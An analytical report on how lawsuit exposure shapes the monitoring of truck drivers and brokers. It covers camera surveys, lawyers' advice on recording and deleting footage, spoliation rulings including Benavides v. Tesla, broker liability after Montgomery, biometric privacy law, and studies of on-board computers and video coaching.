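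Video can also help clear a driver who has blamed himself. After a Greyhound bus hit a concrete barrier in California, the driver first said he might have fallen asleep. According to FreightWaves, driver-facing video showed that he was alert, and federal investigators blamed poorly visible markings on the barrier.

Transport Topics also reports an estimate that driver-facing footage leads to a settlement rather than a trial in 86% of cases. This is weak evidence that video causes settlements, because few truck injury suits reach trial anyway.

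### The lawyers' advice to record selectively

88% of the legal experts preferred event-triggered driver-facing cameras, and 12% preferred continuous ones. (In CCJ's *How drivers, legal experts and insurers feel about driver-facing cameras*, the ATRI researcher Alex Leslie recalled the first figure as 83%, but his later slides give 88%.) Most preferred event-triggered cameras even though 77% of the experts had seen at least one fail to capture critical driver behaviour. Only 42% had seen a continuous camera capture something damaging.

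Those two figures don't measure how often each problem occurs, because a lawyer who has handled 50 cases with triggered cameras and two with continuous ones has had many more chances to see the first kind fail. Still, most of these lawyers had seen triggered cameras miss things and preferred them anyway. A triggered camera may miss the fleet's best evidence in one case, but continuous video gives plaintiffs' lawyers hours of ordinary driving to search in every case. Leslie explained that they could look for small lapses unrelated to the crash and use them to sway a jury.

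Heavy Duty Trucking reports other recommendations from the experts that follow the same reasoning. Fleets should keep footage of an incident until the deadline for suing has passed, which is two years in most cases, and periodically delete footage in which nothing happened, including clips from coaching sessions. They should record video without sound. They should avoid labelling trivial behaviour as an "incident", because each label is a record of apparent negligence. Leslie (2024), in *Industry Use and Perspectives on Driver-Facing Cameras*, adds that triggers should be less sensitive and that false alarms should not count as events. The advice to delete applies to footage that the fleet has no duty to preserve, and deleting it under a written policy is safer than deciding clip by clip.

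Coaching raises the same problem. One expert told ATRI that a record of coaching followed by improvement demonstrates a safety culture, but repeated coaching about a habit that later causes a crash can count against the carrier. The experts concluded that poor coaching can be worse than none. This is sound legal advice but troubling safety policy, because the drivers who most need coaching are also the most likely to generate records that can be used against the carrier.

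In a J. J. Keller survey that preceded ATRI's, fleets rated a company's liability for failing to act on footage highest among legal issues, at 4.24 out of 5. Brandon Wiseman, a transportation lawyer, told FreightWaves that collecting data and doing nothing with it creates additional liability, and that looking at it and ignoring it is worse. A fleet can reduce this risk by reviewing more of its footage, which improves monitoring, or by collecting less, which weakens it. Less sensitive triggers both help and hurt monitoring, because they give managers fewer false alarms but miss a driver who looks at his phone for five seconds and doesn't brake.

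Not recording also carries legal risk. Plaintiffs can ask why a fleet with triggered cameras did not record continuously, and Leslie warned that fleets without driver-facing cameras must prepare for similar questions now that others are adopting them. His 2024 slides advise such fleets to adopt and document safety procedures that make the cameras redundant, and to document any extraordinary cost of storing the footage. The slides also advise against buying road-facing systems that contain an inactive driver-facing camera, presumably because it is hard to explain to a jury why the company left it off. Widespread adoption can therefore put pressure on the remaining fleets even if no court has ever required a camera, though some may respond by documenting better reasons for not recording rather than by recording.

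### What insurers require and pay for

Insurers in ATRI's survey pushed cameras less than one would expect if litigation exposure reached fleets mainly through premiums. According to Heavy Duty Trucking, 35% of the insurers required road-facing cameras and none required driver-facing ones. While 79% recommended event-triggered driver-facing cameras, only 25% helped with the cost of equipment and installation, and only 21% gave a premium discount for using them, ranging from 1% to 10%.

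For a small fleet that pays about $20,000 a year to insure a truck, a saving of 1% to 10%, the insurers' range, is worth $200 to $2,000. In the J. J. Keller survey, 82% of fleets without cameras said they would need a saving of at least 10%, the top of that range, before installing them.

Fleets themselves report discounts more often. Driscoll found that 58% of fleets with cameras had received one, and 65% of Teletrac Navman's respondents said their premiums had fallen since they invested in safety technology. The surveys may not conflict, because Driscoll counted every kind of camera and a few large insurers could cover many fleets. But a premium can also fall because a fleet had fewer crashes or changed its cover, so Teletrac Navman's respondents could not easily know how much of the fall was due to the equipment.

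The insurers rated driver-facing footage at 7.1 out of 10 for resolving claims and 7.9 for improving safety. Leslie ties the 7.9 to coaching with the footage, so it may be a rating of the coaching rather than the camera. Most of the insurers also said that policyholders who installed the cameras had improved safety by 10% to 45%. That range is too wide to be very useful and needs testing against crash data.

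### What drivers think

Monitoring reduces drivers' privacy, and fleets worry that cameras will make drivers quit. ATRI reports that the 650 drivers in its survey who already worked with driver-facing cameras gave them an average approval of 2.24 out of 10. *Research: Truck Drivers Mistrust Driver-Facing Cameras* (Wendt, 2023) gives 2.6 for the same group.

The lower figure, 2.24, is almost certainly right. Transport Topics reports that road-facing cameras scored 8.19, which was 266% higher than driver-facing ones. That matches a driver-facing score of 2.24, whereas 2.6 would make the difference 215%. Wendt's article also differs from ATRI's release on how much lower women rated the protection of their privacy than men did, giving 24% instead of 34%.

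Drivers' ratings varied widely, and Leslie told CCJ that the average is what one would get if about three drivers gave a zero for every one who gave a ten. Drivers who had used the cameras rated them more than twice as high as those who never had. Using the cameras may improve drivers' opinions of them, but drivers who hate cameras may also avoid the fleets that have them. Some women told ATRI that employees who reviewed the footage had commented on their appearance or sexually harassed them.

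These answers seem to conflict with Teletrac Navman's finding that 87% of fleets see positive driver sentiment after installing safety technology. But that question covered much more than driver-facing cameras, and fleet operators answered it, whose drivers may not tell them everything.

Drivers and defence lawyers want some of the same things for different reasons. Drivers gave triggered cameras 22% higher approval than continuous ones, and they too wanted less sensitive triggers and less fault-finding. Their most common suggestion was that fleets should look at footage only after a crash, which would give fleets evidence for court but almost no monitoring. Only about 4% of the drivers proposed this, though, as most made no suggestion (77.5%, according to FleetOwner). Drivers seem to object less to monitoring when they benefit from it. Those whose fleets used the footage for initial training,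 continuing coaching and the design of safety programmes gave the cameras 87% higher approval than those whose fleets used it for none of these.

### What executives told ATRI in 2020

For its earlier study of nuclear verdicts, ATRI interviewed insurance professionals and lawyers on both sides, mostly in the second half of 2019. It also surveyed fleets and insurers separately about the effects of litigation. Murray and colleagues found most of their interviewees through recommendations from other interviewees, and they describe the survey responses on safety as limited.

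They concluded that larger carriers may be updating their training and procedures because of the threat of a large verdict, citing the "dramatic increase" in event cameras as the leading example. They also said that cameras and similar technology may be more useful for producing the data needed to decide who was at fault than for directly improving safety. If so, the main effect of lawsuits has been to produce more evidence. The insurers' higher rating for safety than for claims, three years later, suggests the opposite, but neither group had measured crashes.

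Respondents also said that carriers that have been through a large verdict or settlement may compare the price of the technology with the cost of crashes and the lawsuits that follow. If cameras cost a fleet $50,000 a year and saved it $30,000 in repairs and lost time, for example, they would be worth buying if they also saved $40,000 in expected legal costs. Carriers made this calculation even when they did not believe they had been negligent.

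But respondents thought that large verdicts did almost nothing to promote safety and typically left carriers with less money for safety technology. One said that rising insurance costs had cut into driver training. Carriers have an interest in saying this because they want smaller verdicts, but the complaint is plausible for a small fleet with thin margins.

The threat of litigation also affected written policies, according to one carrier's senior vice president of safety, who told Murray and colleagues that plaintiffs' lawyers had made carriers pay more attention to the wording of policies, training and websites. Carriers could therefore not be as clear about their expectations, the executive said, and "must leave room for exceptions". If a policy tells drivers to stay below 20 miles per hour on ice, a plaintiff can easily prove that a driver doing 30 broke it. It is harder to prove that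 a driver broke an instruction to adjust speed to the conditions, but that instruction is also less help to a trainee in an ice storm. This is one person's remark, however, and ATRI did not examine any policies to see whether they had become vaguer.

### From motives to causes

Fleets say they buy cameras partly to protect themselves from blame and the cost of claims, so litigation exposure probably caused some of the spread of cameras. The surveys cannot show how much, because respondents could tick several motives and, in the published results, nobody had to say whether they would have bought the camera without the threat of lawsuits. A fleet that ticks insurance, driver safety and driver well-being might have bought the camera for any one of those reasons. People also tend to explain a purchase by what it turned out to be good for, and vendors had been advertising cameras as a legal defence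 for years.

Fear of lawsuits also kept some fleets from buying driver-facing cameras. One reason Wendt lists is carriers' concern that the systems would magnify driver negligence. A survey of camera owners misses those fleets. The risk of lawsuits could have led fleets to install more road-facing cameras and fewer driver-facing ones, which would fit the lawyers' estimates and the insurers' requirements.

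Truck-by-truck data, like the data the economist Thomas Hubbard used to study on-board computers, would be better evidence. ATRI's current camera study won't settle the question because it cannot compare carriers that use the cameras with carriers that decided against them. Its data form, *Driver Facing Camera Research*, collects safety figures from before and after installation, but only from carriers that have fully deployed the cameras.

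The surveys give a stronger account of how lawsuits shape the recordings themselves. Lawyers advised fleets to avoid units with an inactive lens and to stop calling minor lapses incidents, so that plaintiffs would have less to find. Privacy and storage costs would also lead a fleet to prefer short clips, but they don't explain this advice. It is unknown how many fleets follow it, because ATRI asked the lawyers what fleets should delete and did not publish a count of what fleets do delete.

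## What courts do with missing, unused and damaging records

The defence lawyers ATRI surveyed advised fleets to record selectively, because they expected plaintiffs to search whatever fleets kept. Court decisions give that advice some support. A company risks sanctions if it loses a recording after a crash, and a larger award against it if it ignored its own alerts. A company that never made the recording has usually broken no rule, unless the device it lacked would have prevented the harm.

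### Going without the device

American lawyers who argue that a company should have bought safety equipment still rely on *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court opinion by Judge Learned Hand. It concerns two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, that left Norfolk, Virginia, for New York in March 1928, each towing three coal barges. Around midnight, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. A gale rose the next day, and the last barge in each tow sank.

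Both tugs had radios aboard, but the sets belonged to the crew and did not work. A working set would have picked up an evening forecast of "fresh to strong" winds. Another master had received that morning's milder forecast, noticed the falling barometer and taken shelter at the breakwater, and three more tows had followed him. Only one towing company on the coast supplied its tugs with radios, which favoured the tug owner. Hand's answer, reprinted for economics students in Whitney's *The T.J. Hooper*, was that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a useful device, so courts must decide what prudence requires. He wrote that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

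Hand did not need to go that far. Some tugs carried radios and others did not, so there was no custom for him to override, and an adequate set was cheap and fairly reliable. On that reasoning, a fleet without cameras is in a worse position than the tug owner was, because even by the lowest survey figure 36% of fleets have cameras, whereas only one company supplied its tugs with radios.

*Safety Technologies & Lawsuits* (Lockridge, 2010) reports the same prediction about collision warnings and similar technology from Phillip Stanfield, an Arizona lawyer who defends carriers. He thought the equipment could become the standard of care, like a fence around a backyard pool. He put the average cost of a fatal crash at about $3 million and estimated that avoiding one would pay for equipping a thousand trucks, which implies about $3,000 per truck. A plaintiff's lawyer could present the same calculation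 to a jury and accuse the fleet of putting profits first.

*Nuclear verdicts and surging premiums* (Cannon, 2026) quotes a manager at Samsara, which sells cameras, as saying that plaintiffs' lawyers now claim a fleet without dashcams falls "below the reasonable standard of care". This is a seller's account of the lawyers' argument, and the manager cited no ruling that accepted it.

The argument is weak on causation. A radio would have let the tugs avoid the gale, but a camera that only stores video does not by itself prevent a crash. The plaintiff would have to show that the fleet would have used the footage to coach the driver, and that coaching would have prevented the crash. Causation is easier to show for a camera that warns a drowsy driver on the spot, and easier still for automatic braking. *The T.J. Hooper* is therefore better authority for requiring devices that intervene than devices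 that only record.

The law of spoliation does not fill the gap either, since it generally requires a party to preserve existing evidence, not to create it. A fleet that never bought cameras, for example, would generally not breach that duty by having no footage.

Buying the equipment gives a fleet more ways to be at fault. Stanfield recalled a driver who had switched off his collision-warning unit and then, far over his legal hours, rear-ended a pickup in daylight. A fleet in that position has to explain what it did to stop drivers from disabling the device.

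### Losing the record

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, in its present form since December 2015, governs lost electronic records in federal court. It applies only when a party should have kept the information because a lawsuit was under way or foreseeable, lost it by failing to take reasonable steps to preserve it, and cannot restore or replace it. If all these conditions are met, the penalty depends on harm and intent.

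| What the judge finds | What the judge may do |
|---|---|
| No harm to the other side's case, and no intent | Nothing under this rule |
| Harm to the other side's case | Order measures no greater than necessary to cure that harm |
| Intent to deprive the other side of the information | Presume it was unfavourable, tell jurors that they may or must presume so, dismiss the case, or enter a default judgment |

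The presumption in the last row is an adverse inference, meaning the judge or jury assumes the missing evidence would have hurt the party that lost it. Even gross carelessness is not enough for a court to apply it.

In *Barry v. Big M Transportation* (2017), a trucking company had failed to preserve data from a truck's engine control module after a crash. The federal judge in Alabama found no intent to deprive the plaintiffs of the data, so he refused both a default judgment and an adverse inference instruction, but he let the jury hear that the data was gone. Jurors can infer on their own that the missing data was unfavorable to the company, so telling them about the loss may hurt a defendant nearly as much as the instruction would.

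The rule also applies to data that somebody else stores. In its *Order Granting-in-Part Motion for Sanctions for Spoliation* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California faulted a car dealership that had sued Chrysler. The dealership made no effort to save its internal emails or its messages from customers, and it did not object as an outside vendor automatically deleted the customer messages. Fleet operators whose camera footage is stored on a vendor's servers run the same risk, as do firms that rent an AI agent and leave its logs with the supplier.

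A company can lose a whole case by destroying evidence. Orrick's *Spoliation by Self-Driving Startup Leads to Terminating Sanctions* (2020) describes a suit between two self-driving companies, WeRide and AllRide. The night before a hearing on WeRide's demands for documents, AllRide disclosed that it had never turned off an automatic deletion setting on its email server. The setting had destroyed emails across the company from before mid-March 2019. Judge Edward Davila struck out the answers of AllRide and two individual defendants and entered default against all three. The setting alone would probably not have led to default, but after the court ordered AllRide to preserve evidence, it had also deleted employees' email accounts and begun using a messaging app that erased messages.

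Most truck injury cases are in state courts, where the rules differ. The leading Texas decision, *Brookshire Brothers v. Aldridge* (2014), concerned video. A customer slipped in a grocery store, and the store saved about eight minutes of footage around the fall and let its system record over the rest. The trial judge told jurors that they could hold the missing footage against the store, and they awarded the customer just over $1 million. The Texas Supreme Court threw out the award. It ruled that judges may give such an instruction only when a party intended to conceal evidence or, in rare cases, negligently lost evidence and left the other side with no meaningful way to present its case. It also told trial judges to decide spoliation questions themselves and generally to keep the dispute away from the jury.

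New York is stricter. Its highest court confirmed in *Pegasus Aviation v. Varig Logistica* (2015) that a judge can order an adverse inference for negligent loss if the other side shows the evidence was relevant. The penalty for a national carrier that forgets to save a clip therefore depends on where the crash happened and which court hears the case.

Courts everywhere consider when the duty to save a record began. Suppose a fleet's cameras record over old video after 30 days, and a lawyer's letter arrives 40 days after a collision. If the collision killed someone, the fleet should have saved the video that day, and the loss is spoliation. If a truck scraped a parked car and nobody complained, the fleet probably had no duty to save anything until the letter came. Lawful deletion like this removes a lot of footage that might have helped an injured person or a safety researcher.

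### The Tesla crash data

*Benavides v. Tesla* is the closest of these cases to a suit over an AI agent, because software was partly in control and the software's maker held the best record of what it had done. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, steers and controls speed while the driver is supposed to supervise. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was using it in his Model S in Key Largo, Florida. According to Insurance Journal (2026), he drove through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour while bending to look for a dropped phone. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. They had been standing beside a parked SUV.

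The car had made a detailed record, which an order by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida describes as a "snapshot" that the car's computer compiles into a single file. Tesla can turn the data into augmented videos that show what the car's systems were "seeing", processing and commanding before a crash. The snapshot is much like an agent log because it combines inputs, intermediate processing and actions.

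Electrek (2025), whose account is hostile to Tesla but draws on the trial transcript, reports that the car sent this file to Tesla's server within about three minutes of the crash and then deleted its own copy. The police and the plaintiffs spent years trying to get it. Tesla said it did not have the data (Thadani and Siddiqui, *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*). A self-described hacker working with the plaintiffs found the data on a chip they had recovered from the car. Tesla later told the court that it did have the data.

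The case reached a jury in July 2025. *Plaintiffs' Expert Says Tesla Deleted Data From Crashed Car* (Bolado, 2025) reports that a crash reconstruction expert told jurors that Tesla had deleted data from the car after the crash. Removing the car's copy after an upload is an ordinary way to free storage, and it does no harm if the company keeps the upload and produces it when asked. But Tesla denied having the uploaded copy, which was more damaging than the deletion. Tesla's lawyer has called the company's handling of the data clumsy and denied any intent to hide it. Whether Tesla intended to hide the data would have mattered a great deal under Rule 37(e) if the data had been permanently lost, but the plaintiffs recovered it before trial.

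Jurors found Tesla 33% at fault. Its share of the compensatory damages was $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, and Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports a further $200 million in punitive damages. Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025) says this departed from earlier cases, in which Tesla had succeeded in blaming the driver alone.

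Nobody can tell how much the missing data contributed to the $200 million. The jury heard claims about Autopilot's design and Tesla's warnings. The June 2025 opinion that sent the case to trial, discussed in Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, also covered Tesla's public statements about what the system could do. Any of this could have angered jurors. The recovered data at least let the plaintiffs argue from the car's own record, and an expert's testimony that the company had deleted data is unlikely to have helped Tesla's credibility.

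Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla's appeal is pending before the Eleventh Circuit. Florida, Alabama and Georgia have filed a brief supporting Tesla. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, they want the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive award to three times compensatory damages. Tesla's share of compensatory damages is about $42.6 million, so the cut would reduce punitive damages to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million.

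The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) raised a question similar to the one about the tugs' radios when it asked the Eleventh Circuit to reject any duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features". Hand would have given an industry's habits less weight than the Chamber does, but he was applying maritime law to a tug owner, while the Eleventh Circuit will apply Florida product liability law to a manufacturer.

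The plaintiffs in *Benavides* were lucky that an expert could search the car's physical computer without Tesla's help. An AI agent that runs on its developer's servers leaves nothing comparable with the person it harms, and may leave little with the deployer. If the developer says it has no log, the other side may be unable to prove otherwise unless someone outside the company holds a copy.

### Alerts that nobody acted on

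Stanfield also warned in 2010 about data that fleets collect but never read. His example was a driver who often brakes hard, a common sign of following too closely, and then rear-ends a car. Stanfield told Lockridge he had seen lawyers use such data against trucking companies, though he named no case.

Lawyers call this notice, meaning that the company knew, or should have known, of a danger in time to act. Notice matters so much because courts generally do not let a plaintiff argue that if a driver braked late in March, he probably braked late in June. They do allow evidence of the March incidents to prove what his employer knew. The alerts therefore reach the jury mainly through a direct claim that the company supervised the driver badly, though jurors who hear them probably do not use them only for that purpose.

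The plaintiff still has to connect the alerts to the crash. Six alerts for following too closely are strong evidence in a rear-end collision but nearly useless if another vehicle crosses the median, as in *Werner*. The company can also argue that talking to the driver would have changed nothing, or that the alerts were false.

Texas changed the value of such evidence in 2021 with House Bill 19, which lets defendants in suits over commercial vehicle crashes insist on a two-phase trial. The law covers suits filed on or after 1 September of that year. Jurors first decide who is liable for compensatory damages and how much they owe, then decide on punitive damages, which Texas calls exemplary damages, in the second phase.

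If the employer admits in time that the driver was its employee and was on the job, the plaintiff generally cannot present evidence in the first phase for an ordinary negligence claim against the employer that depends on the driver's negligence. Negligent training and supervision are typical examples. The law lists exceptions for basic facts, such as whether the driver had a licence, was over the legal driving hours or was using a phone. Evidence that a safety regulation was broken is admissible only if it tends to prove what caused the injury and the regulation sets a specific duty for the defendant, its employee or its equipment. Properly authenticated photographs and video of the vehicles involved are presumed admissible.

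Suppose a Texas fleet ignored six hard-braking alerts before a rear-end crash. Under the old approach, the jury could hear about the alerts while deciding how much the injured person should receive. Now, if the fleet admits responsibility for its driver, the first phase of the trial will be mostly about the crash. If the plaintiff has a case for gross negligence, the jury can hear about the alerts in the second phase, when it decides whether the company knew of an extreme risk and went ahead anyway. The Werner jury heard all the evidence in a single trial in 2018, before the new approach applied.

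The law could improve monitoring, because fleets that avoided telematics for fear of creating evidence now have less to fear. It could also weaken monitoring by giving fleets less reason to read the data they already collect, since ignoring an alert now carries less legal risk in ordinary cases. Punitive damages still deter the worst neglect, but even Werner's jury rejected gross negligence, so the second phase of trial is probably a remote threat for most fleets.

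### Brokers and the files they keep on carriers

The same question of what a company should have known now applies nationwide to freight brokers, which match shippers' loads with trucking companies. In *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II*, which the US Supreme Court decided on 14 May 2026, Shawn Montgomery lost a leg when a truck veered off an Illinois highway and hit him while he was parked on the shoulder. The broker C.H. Robinson had hired the truck's owner, Caribe Transport II, to carry the load. According to Barnes & Thornburg (2026), Caribe had a "conditional" federal safety rating at the time, with documented deficiencies in driver qualifications, working hours, maintenance and crash rates.

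Montgomery sued C.H. Robinson for choosing the carrier negligently. The broker replied that the Federal Aviation Administration Authorization Act, which despite its name also deregulated much of trucking, barred the claim. The Act stops states from enforcing laws related to the prices, routes or services of carriers and brokers, but makes an exception for states' authority over motor vehicle safety. Two lower courts sided with the broker. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for all nine justices, held that a duty to take ordinary care in choosing a carrier concerns motor vehicles and falls within the exception.

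In *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court sent the case back to the Seventh Circuit without finding C.H. Robinson negligent, setting a vetting standard or ordering brokers to keep any record. Greg Feary, a transport lawyer, said in Heavy Duty Trucking's *How the Supreme Court Broker Liability Ruling Could Reshape Trucking's Safety Landscape* that the ruling mostly restored the law as it had stood until 2023, since only the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits had blocked such suits.

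Justice Brett Kavanaugh's concurrence, which Justice Samuel Alito joined, is the closest thing to guidance. Crowell & Moring's *Bad Match, Big Consequences* (2026) quotes him adopting an assurance from the plaintiff's lawyer that a broker will be safe "if it's asking the hard questions of the carrier". Kavanaugh also expected proximate cause, the ground on which Werner won, to protect brokers from excessive liability, as Husch Blackwell's *Supreme Court Clears Path for Negligent-Hiring Claims Against Transportation Brokers* (2026) notes.

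Crowell & Moring, a law firm, told brokers to document how they vet carriers. Feary said that small brokers often have no vetting process and will need a selection protocol they can show to insurers. In Transport Topics' *Broker Liability Ruling May Be Less Harsh Than Feared*, the founder of Project44 said that brokers need real-time compliance data and audit trails able to withstand legal scrutiny, which his company sells. The lawyers' advice is sensible, because a broker that asked hard questions will want to prove it. But a broker could satisfy Kavanaugh's description with a modest written policy and a file for each carrier, and the ruling doesn't require a live data feed.

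Then in July 2026 a Dallas County jury returned a $604 million verdict against the freight broker C.H. Robinson, the carrier Lupus Superior and the carrier's driver. In 2021 the driver had run into stopped traffic in Mississippi, and three people died trapped in their vehicles. *$604 Million Verdict Tests Broker Liability After Supreme Court Ruling* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that the jury gave the broker the largest share of responsibility. The plaintiffs' lawyers say that federal regulators had flagged the carrier for unsafe driving, and that the driver had told both companies he was too sick to continue. If he did tell them, the broker had much more specific notice of the danger than any safety score would give.

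C.H. Robinson reads its files differently. Its chief financial officer said that the carrier had safely completed almost 270 loads for the company and held the highest federal safety rating, which regulators left in place after reviewing the crash. Law360's *Transpo Tracker* reports that a judge has since confirmed the verdict, and the company has said it will appeal. According to Feary, a Texas plaintiff could probably have brought such a claim before *Montgomery*, so the verdict is weaker evidence of the Supreme Court decision's effect than the headlines suggest.

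Brokers have changed how they choose carriers anyway. Claims Journal's *Landmark Supreme Court Ruling Is Upending How America Moves Its Goods* (2026) describes an Illinois broker, Daniel Ilg, who used to choose among 15,000 to 18,000 carriers and now uses a little over 8,000. His staff screen carriers only on government safety data and disregard what they have learned from working with a carrier for years. Ilg expects the government data to hold up better in court, though he does not think that half of his carriers suddenly became unsafe.

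This is only one firm, but it is an unusually clear example of litigation exposure changing both a decision and the record behind it. The new process is much easier to audit. It picks safer trucks only if the official scores alone predict crashes better than the scores and the staff's experience did together, and Ilg's account gives no reason to think they do.

Closer monitoring carries legal risk for brokers. The Dallas plaintiffs argued that C.H. Robinson controlled the shipment closely enough to be liable for the crash, while the company says it did not "direct, supervise or control" the driver. Commercial Carrier Journal's *Broker Liability Shifts After SCOTUS Ruling & $604M C.H. Robinson Verdict* (2026) describes brokers as walking a tightrope between overseeing carriers and controlling them. A broker that tracks a truck all day and sends its driver instructions can better prevent a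 crash than one that only checks a carrier's rating and files it, but it is also easier to portray as the driver's boss. The law may therefore push brokers to keep thorough records of how they chose a carrier but involve themselves little in what happens on the road.

### Liability for recording people

A company can also be sued for the recording itself. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a private company to give written notice and get a written release before it collects a fingerprint, a voiceprint or a scan of face geometry. The company must also publish a schedule for destroying the data. A person can sue without proving any injury beyond the violation, and can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one.

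In one of the best-known suits, *Rogers v. BNSF Railway*, truck drivers challenged the use of fingerprint scanners at the gates of the railway's Illinois yards. In 2022, a jury found 45,600 reckless or intentional violations, which at $5,000 each came to $228 million. The judge later ordered a new trial on damages, and the railway settled for $75 million.

Driver-facing cameras raise a harder question, because the Act does not treat an ordinary photograph as biometric data. The answer depends on whether software measures the driver's face. In *Karling v. Samsara*, a truck driver alleged that the vendor's cameras did this without his written consent. A federal judge in Chicago refused to dismiss the case in 2022, but that ruling did not decide whether the cameras broke the law. Still, the suit gives fleets a reason to be wary of the cameras, while a Samsara manager warns them that plaintiffs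 will fault a truck without one.

The legal risk comes mostly from analyzing the video. A camera that only saves a clip after hard braking has little to do with face geometry, but one that identifies the driver or checks his eyes for signs of sleep might rely on it. The Act could therefore discourage live monitoring, the function most likely to prevent a crash, without discouraging the recording of evidence for court.

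In practice a signed form removes most of the risk and costs far less than giving up the software. In 2023 Illinois's highest court ruled that each scan was a separate violation, so a driver scanned twice a day could build up hundreds of claims in a year. In August 2024 the legislature limited each person to one recovery for repeated collection by the same method. For a fleet that scanned 200 drivers' faces without consent, the maximum is now $200,000 if it was negligent and $1 million if it was reckless.

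## What field trials and econometric studies show about monitoring truck drivers

American trucking companies began putting computers in their trucks around 1990, long before the large verdicts of the 2010s. Economists have studied why, and their answers help show how much of today's monitoring can be attributed to lawsuits.

### On-board computers before the verdicts

Baker and Hubbard (2004), in *Contractibility and Asset Ownership*, describe two early kinds of device:

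| | Trip recorder | Electronic vehicle monitoring system |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Speed, acceleration, braking, fuel use, engine performance | The same, plus live location and short text messages |
| When the carrier gets it | When the driver returns to base | Location and messages during the trip |
| Price in 1992 | About $500 | $3,000 to $4,000, or about $150 a month |

A trip recorder's data arrives too late to help a dispatcher, so carriers bought these devices mainly to check how drivers drove and to maintain engines. Carriers that paid six to eight times as much for a live system also wanted to know where their trucks were and be able to change plans.

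Carriers had a commercial reason to check driving. On a long haul, a driver may speed and then take a long break, which gets the load there on time but burns more fuel and wears out the truck. Owner-operators, who drive their own trucks, pay for that fuel and wear, but company drivers don't. Baker and Hubbard used Census surveys from 1987 and 1992 to test whether on-board computers changed how people drove. Trucks with computers had better fuel economy, and the difference was larger for company drivers than for owner-operators. If the computers had only helped mechanics tune engines, both groups should have gained about equally, so some of the gain probably came from company drivers changing their habits.

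Hubbard (1998) compared the use of on-board computers across carriers, shippers and types of haul to see where monitoring was most valuable. In the published version, *The Demand for Monitoring Technologies* (2000), Hubbard concluded that its value for influencing drivers was high where drivers could easily use the job for their own benefit and where their effort mattered. It was also high where carriers gained from proving to insurers what their drivers had done. That last reason is close to a litigation motive, since insurers care about driving largely because crashes lead to claims.

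Hubbard, in *Information, Decisions, and Productivity*, estimated that by 1997 the advanced computers had improved dispatch enough to raise capacity utilisation by 13% in the trucks that had them and by 3% across the industry, a gain worth billions of dollars. Baker and Hubbard (2002), in *Make Versus Buy in Trucking*, found that better monitoring of drivers led shippers to use their own trucks more, while better coordination led them to hire outside carriers more.

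By 2005 many large fleets had this equipment. In *Factors Underlying the Adoption of New Safety Technologies*, Corsi, Cantor and colleagues (2007) surveyed 415 of the largest carriers and found that 53% had GPS on at least some trucks and 44% had on-board trip computers. Only 14% had electronic logbooks. Small fleets, which the survey left out, were probably further behind.

Fear of nuclear verdicts therefore can't explain why large fleets first adopted telematics, though it may have helped spread the equipment to smaller fleets later. It better explains why fleets buy cameras. A camera doesn't help a dispatcher find a return load, so a fleet that buys one is paying mostly for evidence or for influence over its drivers. If verdicts had never grown, most large fleets would probably still track their trucks, but fewer would film their drivers.

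### Event video and coaching at two carriers

Comparing crash rates at fleets with and without cameras is a poor way to find out whether cameras work. Dammen (2005), in *The Effects of Safety Practices, Technology Adoption, and Firm Characteristics*, points out that firms with high accident rates may adopt safety practices to lower them. If so, cameras that prevent crashes could look ineffective or even harmful.

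Jeffrey Hickman and Richard Hanowski of the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute followed the same drivers before and after coaching began, and the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration published their results in *Evaluating the Safety Benefits of a Low-Cost Driving Behavior Management System* (2010). They studied 50 trucks at each of two carriers. Each truck had a DriveCam event recorder with one lens on the road and one on the driver. When a truck braked, swerved or jolted hard enough, the recorder saved video of the eight seconds before and the four seconds after. The vendor's analysts watched each clip, discarded false alarms such as potholes, and scored what the driver had done wrong.

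For the first four weeks, the recorders ran silently, and managers could not see the clips unless there was a crash. For the next 13 weeks, a light on the recorder flashed whenever it saved a clip, and managers could watch the clips and coach the drivers. The main outcome was the number of genuine safety-related events per 10,000 miles. The analysis covered 36 drivers at Carrier A, a long-haul company, and 41 at Carrier B, which delivered beverages and paper goods locally. The last two rows of the table are the trial's event counts divided by its mileage.

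| Events per 10,000 miles | Carrier A, before | Carrier A, during | Carrier B, before | Carrier B, during |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All events | 1.9 | 1.2 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| Severe events | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Driver not wearing a seat belt | 0.72 | 0.29 | 3.02 | 0.50 |
| Following too closely | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.71 |

The overall rate fell by 38% at Carrier A and 52% at Carrier B. Hickman and Hanowski called both reductions statistically significant, with p-values of 0.046 and 0.03. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the programme did nothing.) But their test statistics show that these are one-sided values, which count chance reductions but not chance increases. The more usual two-sided test, which they had assumed when choosing their sample size, would double the values to about 0.09 and 0.06, both above the conventional threshold of 0.05. The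 falls in severe events were not significant even on the one-sided test.

Increased seat belt use accounts for more than half of the improvement at Carrier A and all of it at Carrier B. Wearing a belt can save a driver's life, but it does little to prevent a crash. Following too closely, which can cause a crash, barely changed at Carrier A and more than doubled at Carrier B, although the count there was only five before coaching.

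Drivers at Carrier B blocked the driver-facing lens in 2 events before coaching began and in 276 afterwards, more than twice the number of valid events that the analysts counted in that period. This is a worse problem for the result, because an analyst can't see an unfastened belt through a covered lens. Some drivers may have started wearing their belts, but others may just have hidden that they weren't. Hickman and Hanowski acknowledge that the sabotage casts some doubt on the result.

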